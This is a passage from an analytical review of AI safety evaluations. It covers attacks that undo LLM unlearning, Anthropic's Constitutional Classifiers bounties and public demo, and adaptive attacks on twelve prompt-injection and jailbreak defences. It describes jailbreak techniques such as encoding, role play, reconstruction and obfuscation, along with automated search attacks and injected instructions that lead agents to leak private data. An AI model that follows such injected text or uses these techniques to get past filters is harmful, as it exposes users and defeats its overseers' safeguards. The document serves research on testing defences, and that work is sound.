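| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Only the first three methods exceeded 0.91, and their attack success rates ranged from 72.8% to 75.3%. RMU had the highest rate and had also done worse on forget quality.

The test used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions on each of 200 invented authors. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on all of them, then applied each unlearning method to make it forget two of the authors. A second language model wrote eight kinds of attack prompt, such as role play and appeals to authority, and revised those that failed. Trying all eight kinds on the 40 questions about the two authors gave 320 results per method. Before unlearning, the model scored 87.5% on the same measure.

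Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the two authors. It is the p-value of a statistical test on the probabilities the two models give to right and wrong answers. A high value means only that the test found no clear difference, and with 40 questions it could easily miss one. The score also doesn't depend on what the model writes. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning cut the probability of a correct answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's response still contained the key word.

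The attack success rate also has problems. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. A person checked ten of these decisions and agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a success.

Guessing may have inflated the rate as well. In the paper's main example, the unlearned model answers "Kuwait City" when asked where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, which anyone could guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with the intact model, which shows how much there was to recover. To find out how much came from guessing, they would also need to attack a model that was never trained on the two invented authors.

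The most direct prompts succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the more elaborate ones. The gap between forget quality and attack success may therefore be due less to clever attacks than to the two metrics measuring different things.

Gupta and colleagues asked the same questions in seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 responses counted as leaks. They identified leaks by word overlap with a reference answer, so the result is not comparable with the judge's ratings. The 2025 survey reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, so a good test still needs several languages.

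Access to the weights remains the greater threat. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, compared both kinds of attack on TOFU and found retraining "substantially more aggressive" than prompting. Together, the results suggest that simple prompts can extract some information from some unlearned models but little about dangerous biology from models treated with RMU, though a few minutes of fine-tuning would probably undo RMU.

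### The objection that attacks teach the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many of these attacks can't show whether knowledge survived, because some of them give the model new information. They also argue that the outcome often depends on how testers ask for an answer.

Feng and colleagues first tested Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have learned anything about the invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though learning about one invented person should not help a model answer questions about another. The questions must therefore contain patterns that help a model pick the right option. An unlearned model could use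 the same patterns after fine-tuning and appear to remember the authors.

They make a similar argument about optimised prefixes. A prefix of 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the right option for 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prefix that Łucki and colleagues used had enough room, in principle, to contain the answers. But their search used only six questions, so it is hard to see how the answers to all the others could have got into the prefix.

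A second experiment strengthens the objection. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used that model and seven questions to find a prefix. When they added the prefix to questions for the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so the gain could not be a reversal of it. The prefix may have carried information from the memorised test, as Feng and colleagues believe, or it may have helped the model use knowledge it already had but expressed poorly. Either way, a higher score after a prefix attack is weak evidence by itself that the attack reversed unlearning.

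Measured accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. With a prefix, the RMU model chose the right multiple-choice letter 53.9% of the time. When Feng and colleagues checked the text it wrote instead, only 26.3% of the answers were correct, and the prefix had helped little. A fine-tuned NPO model likewise regained much more accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters rather than those of the full answers. Someone planning harm needs usable text, so the letter score may overstate the danger.

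They incorrectly write that RMU reached 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set. Łucki and colleagues report that figure for five examples from the forget set, and the difference matters because forget-set texts can contain the answers. The correct comparison for harmless examples is 61.6% after ten examples.

The objection is strongest against fine-tuning on similar questions and against optimised prefixes. It does not explain why deleting weights restores the RMU model's accuracy, or why rounding weights restores knowledge after other unlearning methods. For RMU, at least, several quite different attacks give the same result, and its training objective explains why. The evidence that knowledge remains is weaker for NPO, because the attacks recovered less and the score depended more on the form of the answer.

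### Whether the recovered answers are genuine

In an informal 2026 experiment, published online without peer review, a researcher took six openly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The problems contain no biology, so the models could not relearn it from them. The RMU version's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. It regained 92% of the accuracy lost in unlearning, the same share Łucki and colleagues found after ten biology examples. A variant of RMU designed to survive later fine-tuning regained less, at 61%.

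The formula can mislead, as it did for another version, unlearned with GradDiff. This method trains a model to do worse on the forget set while preserving its performance on other text. The version's recovery was 59%, but its MMLU accuracy also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had apparently damaged the model so badly that it was guessing in every subject, and the mathematics training repaired it, raising its biology score along with the others.

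The researcher then examined what the models wrote after a different attack, which subtracted a direction from their activations. The written reasoning supported only 40% of the RMU model's newly correct answers and 47% of the RMU variant's. In the remaining cases, the explanation contradicted the answer, failed to support it or made no sense.

Many of the newly correct answers seemed to reflect real knowledge, and the results do not show that more than half of the recovery was false. Even when the models answered a question correctly both before and after the attack, only 60% to 63% of the answers had sound reasoning. Unlearning had made the models worse at explaining their answers in general. On this comparison, a newly correct answer was somewhat less likely to be genuine than an old one. The samples were small, so the exact shares are uncertain.

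Łucki and colleagues had noticed a similar mismatch. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation with the RMU model, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest test scores did not necessarily produce the most readable text. Fluent answers therefore don't prove that the knowledge has been recovered, nor do high multiple-choice scores prove that an attacker would get useful help.

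The 2026 experiment also tested whether unlearning only teaches a model to refuse. In the RMU variant, subtracting the direction responsible for refusals cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not improve. Refusal and unlearning seem to be separate mechanisms in that model, even though similar techniques can defeat both. Unlearning can also weaken refusal. A version trained to say that it doesn't know the answer refused none of the harmful requests in the test, while the original model had refused 98%.

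### Controls that separate recovery from relearning

The most informative control is a model that never learned the forgotten facts. If the same attack raises its score as much as the unlearned model's, both models are learning the facts from the attack. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes comparison with a model retrained without the forget set as the gold standard in older work on unlearning, but says such retraining is too expensive for modern language models. Researchers can still retrain when they use small models or invented facts. They can also use a model that is older than the facts, as Feng and colleagues did with Phi-1.5.

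In the earlier example, an attack raised an unlearned model's score from 30% to 57%. Suppose that the same attack brings a model that never learned the facts to 40%, and the original model to 66%. The attacked scores then give

(57 − 40) / (66 − 40) ≈ 65%,

which is lower than the uncorrected 79% because some of the gain came from teaching or better guessing. If the model without the knowledge had also reached 57%, the corrected recovery would be zero.

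Researchers can run the same attack on the original model to check whether the attack simply improves test-taking. A general test such as MMLU serves a similar purpose, as the GradDiff result shows. For attacks on activations, researchers can subtract random directions of the same size for comparison. In the 2026 experiment, random directions produced no significant recovery, so the effect depended on the chosen direction.

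Fine-tuning on mathematics avoids teaching the model biology, and Deeb and Roger's use of independent facts prevents it from working out one answer from another. Researchers should also vary the question format, because multiple-choice training may only teach the model to pick a letter. It would also help to record how many examples each model needs. If the unlearned model regains the facts after ten examples and a model that never had them needs thousands, some of the knowledge had probably survived.

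Feng and colleagues recommend limiting how much information an attack may add, though they admit that nobody can measure this precisely, and reporting results for several forms of answer. They also suggest testing whether a very short prompt can make the model reproduce a much longer text from the forget set. Such a prompt is too short to contain the text, so success would be strong evidence that the model had kept it. Failure would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, since a model can know a fact without having memorised a particular passage about it.

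## Anthropic's bounty and public demo for its input and output filters

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, whereas an output filter only blocks it. In early 2025, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, a filter system for its Claude models. Outsiders attacked it first in a paid bounty for invited participants and then in a demo open to everyone. Anthropic's researchers also ran an automated test. The three tests used different versions of the filters, so a result from one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

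### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) bases its filters on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the rules for chemical weapons permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the filters would block too many harmless questions.

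A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this collection by translating the examples, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks, and they add harmless material from other sources. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters.

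Two classifiers, both language models, learn from these examples. The input classifier reads the user's message and also learns to block attempts to agree on a code that would make a harmful answer look innocent. The output classifier reads only the answer. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer while the model is still writing it.

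The training examples have one label for each complete answer, but the output classifier has to judge unfinished ones. Sharma and colleagues train it to predict the label from every partial answer, using

p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far.

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At first, each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. Once ω reaches 1, only the highest score so far counts, as in real use, where one score above the threshold ends the answer. If the scores so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, p is 0.3 at the start of training and 0.8 at the end.

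### The grading rubric

Sharma and colleagues judged whether an attack had worked by comparing its answers with those of a model without safeguards. For each question, a language model turned the unguarded model's answers into a rubric listing their key points. A grading model then counted how many of these points appeared in the attacker's answer.

If the unguarded answers to a question contain 10 points on average, an attacker's answer with five points has half the detail. That was enough to earn money in the bounty, but an answer would need about 10 points to count as similarly detailed.

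The grading rubric rewards long answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, either by getting very long answers that collected points through volume or by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless. They conclude that the grading was weaker than the filters. That conclusion suits the filters' designers, but it is plausible, because counting points doesn't distinguish general chemistry from instructions that someone could follow. For the same reason, a short answer containing the one fact an attacker lacked could score too low.

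The table compares the three tests.

| | Bounty | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 339 participants who passed at least one question |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | No human attackers | About 3,700 hours |
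| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

### The bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with people who look for security flaws. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants attacked a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got it to answer. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

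Participants had black-box access, but Anthropic also described the system's architecture to them. For most of the programme, they could submit a report, learn which answers contained at least half the detail, and try once more. A real attacker without expert knowledge would not get this feedback.

The figure of 3,000 hours is conservative. Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and a survey of participants to estimate the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate works out to about 26 hours per active participant, though people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

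None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that threshold. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore holds at both thresholds, but the results at the lower one show that a fair amount of information got through. The choice of questions also mattered, since over 30 reports answered the easiest question at the lower threshold and only four answered the hardest.

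One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak because a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report because the classifier had worked, although the same error in a deployed product would have given an attacker the answers.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training lowered the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had changed many questions so much that even an unguarded model's answers were no longer harmful.

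The prototype's biggest problem was that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Blocking that much made it impossible to sell, and also much harder to attack. The bounty is therefore good evidence that a very strict filter can resist skilled people for two months, but much weaker evidence that a filter customers would tolerate could do the same.

### The automated test

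For the second test, the researchers built new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, limited the forbidden subject to chemical weapons, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, reports that 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The paper reports the same result, but for 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the training data.

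This test was stricter on the filters than the bounty in one respect. An answer counted as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones, whereas the bounty required half the detail.

However, the attack set was static. Some prompts targeted filtered systems in general, but nobody revised a prompt after the filters blocked it. The researchers also set the blocking thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms, which may have made the result look slightly better. The 86% is not the rate for ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the researchers first discarded prompts that failed against a model without safeguards.

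The new filters refused far less harmless traffic. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a statistically insignificant increase. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

The 0.38-point increase comes from blocking chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the bounty's broader rules, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%. That is far below 44%, but no bounty participant had attacked that version.

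### The public demo

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the filters online. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. These figures include only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo in more than 800,000 chats, so about 2.4% of people passed at least one question.

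Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entry borderline, because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. The other two also obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

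The successful attacks used familiar techniques: encoding text, role play, replacing revealing words with harmless ones, and prompt injection (planting instructions in the text the model reads).

Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of an unguarded model. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also rechecked the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so grading errors probably had little effect on the outcome.

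Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader when an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally update them and investigate suspicious users. However, a real attacker may have longer than a week.

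People sometimes confuse the demo with the bounty. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a "bug bounty program" in which somebody found one universal jailbreak, but this matches the demo, since participants in the original bounty found none.

### The successor system

In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The design proved weaker than the first bounty had suggested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found four jailbreaks of a two-classifier system on the same model, which got it to answer all the questions at half the detail. The attackers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find.

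The attacks took advantage of the input and output classifiers working separately. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless and have the model reassemble them. Obfuscation attacks disguise the answer, so a classifier that doesn't also receive the question may not recognise it as harmful. Such attacks can also make the model less capable, so an attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive wrong answers. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

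Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but used 50% more compute. They then added a classifier that needs less compute to screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the exchange classifier.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. The main model already computes activations while it writes, and the probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight and adds up the results. This costs almost nothing. If the total is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system calculates

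final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

A higher score means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −1 give a final score of 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

The probe scores every token, so it can easily raise false alarms. During training, the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not get a whole answer flagged. They also give the most weight to the parts of an answer where the probe's scores for harm are highest. Otherwise, training would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening of any answer that later turns harmful.

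The table gives the results for all four versions. Each campaign used eight questions. A "high-risk" attack got answers to at least six of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A "universal" attack did so for all eight.

| System | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks | Relative cost of filtering | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
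| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop.

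Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, with 0.005 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the oldest system. But this rate is based on a single attack, so it is very uncertain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk attacks on average. If attackers find them independently, the chance of seeing one or none is still about 12%. At the two-stage system's rate, that chance is almost 50%, so the figures do not show that the final system is more secure than the two-stage one.

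For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with their rubrics. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the later systems may be better than they appear in the raw comparison.

The counts of zero universal jailbreaks apply only to the bounties. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, believes it developed the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack required was whether the system had blocked each input.

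The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic says the new filters add roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7% for the filters of 2025. It also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a different filter and a small sample. In the successor paper's comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long "shadow" deployment, in which the final system screened real traffic as a trial alongside the live service.

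### Whether a partial jailbreak matters

A partial jailbreak can also be dangerous, because someone who already knows most of a process may need only one answer. In the bounty, nine reports described jailbreaks that got answers to at least seven of the ten questions at half the detail.

Sharma and colleagues chose the universal criterion with a different attacker in mind, a person without expert knowledge who wants a model's help with a long scientific process. This person can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the jailbreak has to work reliably. It also has to work for nearly every question in the process and produce specific instructions.

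They illustrate this with a process of many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers were of any use, the chance of completing ten steps would be

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at each step is independent of the others. A real attacker could try again, or look up a missing step elsewhere. The argument for the universal criterion is therefore convincing if the attacker is a novice who depends on the model throughout, but weak if the attacker is an expert who needs help with only one step.

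All four winners of the public demo obtained detailed answers to all eight questions, yet Anthropic counted only one universal jailbreak. The distinction is useful to a provider because others can reuse a universal method on new questions, but it makes no difference to somebody who wanted those eight answers.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, which include protections against misuse for hacking, without finding a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the government had evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic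 argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

Techzine reports that security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the underlying report, denies that it described a jailbreak. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work. Her judgement carries more weight than Anthropic's, although she signed an open letter against the restrictions.

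Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new way of grading partial successes. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* describes a scale for hacking jailbreaks that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Breadth, meaning how many tasks a jailbreak works for, is now only one of four factors. The others are how much capability the jailbreak adds, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it.

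### Bounties on 2026 models

Anthropic still pays for universal jailbreaks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). The program covers deployed systems with ASL-3 protections, the company's name for a stricter set of safeguards.

The latest published results come from bounties on Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers that ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026. On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had compared the best human submissions with those of its own automated attack system. The human participants and the system had attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons. The system did better in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

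Anthropic aimed to outperform the hundreds of participants in its bounty combined, and it considers that goal met. The announcement gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the human participants or the automated system answered all eight questions in detail. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that nobody has independently validated the result. Anthropic may also have given its system advantages that bounty participants lacked, such as more queries or better knowledge of the filters.

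If the comparison is sound, the results of the human bounties considerably understated what an attacker could get past these classifiers. A criminal with a similar tool would still have to evade the other safeguards, which Anthropic says include monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

Outside counts suggest that newer models resist more known jailbreaks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut Fable's testing short, so the last figure is too low for a fair comparison.

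A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that its biological-weapons classifiers had been switched off for 11 months for exchanges with contractors. A bounty on the classifiers could not have revealed this, because its participants attacked a system with the filters on.

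## Twelve published language-model defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked twelve defences from many different designers, whereas Anthropic's bounties tested one company's filters. They released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, listing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among their employers. The study is about how researchers test defences, so its success rates are evidence about the earlier tests, not a ranking of the defences.

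Some of the twelve defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file. The target is usually an agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a calendar. If the agent reads the hidden instructions while working for an honest user, it may follow them and, for example, send private data to a stranger.

### Four groups of defences

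Prompting defences add text that reminds the model of its task. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model distinguish the user's request from other text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, uses an automated search to find text that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it for prompt injection. These two prompt-injection defences put untrusted data in a separate type of message and train the model to ignore any instructions in it.

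Filtering defences place a separate classifier before or after the model. PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and Meta's PromptGuard are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product.

Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text, so the system flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the untrusted text rather than the user.

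### The search loop

All the attackers used the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to the goal, selecting the most promising, and using the results to update the next proposals. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not robust if any version of this loop defeats it. They used four versions and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defence.

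The gradient attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which token changes would make the harmful answer more likely. This works well on images, where pixels can change by tiny amounts, but text has no value halfway between two words. Nasr and colleagues consider the method unreliable for language models and used it only against RPO.

The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model without safety training. Over five rounds, it proposes a text, receives the defended system's output and a score, and tries again. After 32 such sessions per case, training adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring proposals more likely. The attacker also receives the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

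The search attacker improves a collection of texts without changing its weights. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads some earlier attempts with their results and writes eight new ones. A second model grades them from 1 to 10, because a yes or no would not show partial progress. The program stores the best text for each combination of length and diversity so that the collection does not fill up with near-copies. A limit of 800 queries allows 100 rounds.

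Human attackers follow the same steps by trial and error.

### Success rates before and after adaptation

The tests used several benchmarks, as the original papers had. HarmBench contains harmful requests. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary office or travel tasks and places an injection in the data it reads. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases and counted a success when the agent carried out the attacker's task. In the StruQ test, the attacker succeeded by making the model print a chosen phrase. In the Data Sentinel test, the attacker had to evade the detector and also switch the model to another task.

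The table shows the best automated result for each defence. The AgentDojo results use Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Group | Defence | Benchmark | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | AgentDojo | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | AgentDojo | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | HarmBench | – | 98% |
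| Training | Circuit Breakers | HarmBench | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Instructions from the Alpaca collection | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | 5% (originally reported: 2%) | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% |
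| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInject | Near zero (originally reported) | Bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | AgentDojo | 0% | 89% |

Nasr and colleagues obtained the AgentDojo figures for fixed attacks by running the benchmark's standard attack. They report no such run for the three defences marked with a dash.

Most of the original papers reported near-zero attack success rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often against Meta-SecAlign and Data Sentinel, but the contrast is weaker in other rows of the table. Without any defence, the standard attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time. Spotlighting, Model Armor and PromptGuard lowered this by only two to four percentage points, so on this model they failed even against an old attack. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting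 defences. In their detailed results, that figure is for Spotlighting combined with the Meta-SecAlign model, which had already been trained to resist injections.

The clearest evidence against fixed attack sets comes from GPT-5 Mini, which had none of the twelve defences. The standard attack never worked on it, so anyone who tested only that attack would have concluded that the model was safe, but the search attacker succeeded in 75% of cases.

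The results for GPT-5 Mini are also the best evidence that some of the defences help. With Spotlighting, the search attacker's success rate fell from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, which holds for the other three models they tested but not for GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger search budget to break GPT-5 Mini too. They also say results vary a lot from run to run, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

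### What the filters cost and prevented

The search attacker received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which makes this a grey-box test. A user of a commercial service would normally see neither. But anyone can download three of the four filters and read the scores from their own copy, so keeping the scores private would mainly protect Model Armor, the fourth.

| Filter | User tasks completed without an attack | Search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search success, GPT-5 Mini |
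|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The task figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median covers only successful attacks. The Protect AI results leave out some attacker tasks that the filter made impossible.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the number of user tasks the agent completed by almost half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the apparent robustness would survive if the filters were tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms. They write that all the filters substantially harmed the agent's usefulness, but their figures show almost no harm from PromptGuard, which also stopped almost no attacks.

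The filters fail partly because they judge text out of context. Many successful injections resembled routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

These results say little about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are larger, cover different content and were not among the twelve.

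### The competition

Over 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a user's task with an attacker's task from AgentDojo, and entrants wrote the text that the agent would read. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which a real attacker normally couldn't, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest successful entry in each challenge won $200, so entrants had a reason to keep working after their first success. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

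These totals depend on how many people tried, and the share of successful submissions is hardly a better measure of a defence. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Perhaps better players tried the defended version, or people had practised on the undefended one first. MELON did seem to make a difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, where it was associated with a fall in the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%.

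Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attacker on the 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 20 (69%).

The human score pools everyone's attempts, while the search attacker ran once per scenario. Pooling makes a large difference even when no individual is especially good. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success in a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is

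1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attacker, and the other two did worse than it. People may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others. The comparison shows that a crowd finds attacks that a single automated run misses, but it is weak evidence that a skilled person outperforms the search attacker. Several independent runs of the search attacker might have closed much of the gap with the crowd.

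Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, slightly overstates the human result in *New prompt injection papers* by saying that the human attackers defeated all the defences. The competition did not include RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel, which Nasr and colleagues tested only with automated attacks.

### Four lessons and their limits

The first lesson Nasr and colleagues draw is that small fixed test sets are misleading. In most of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, but in security the attacker will choose unfamiliar ones.

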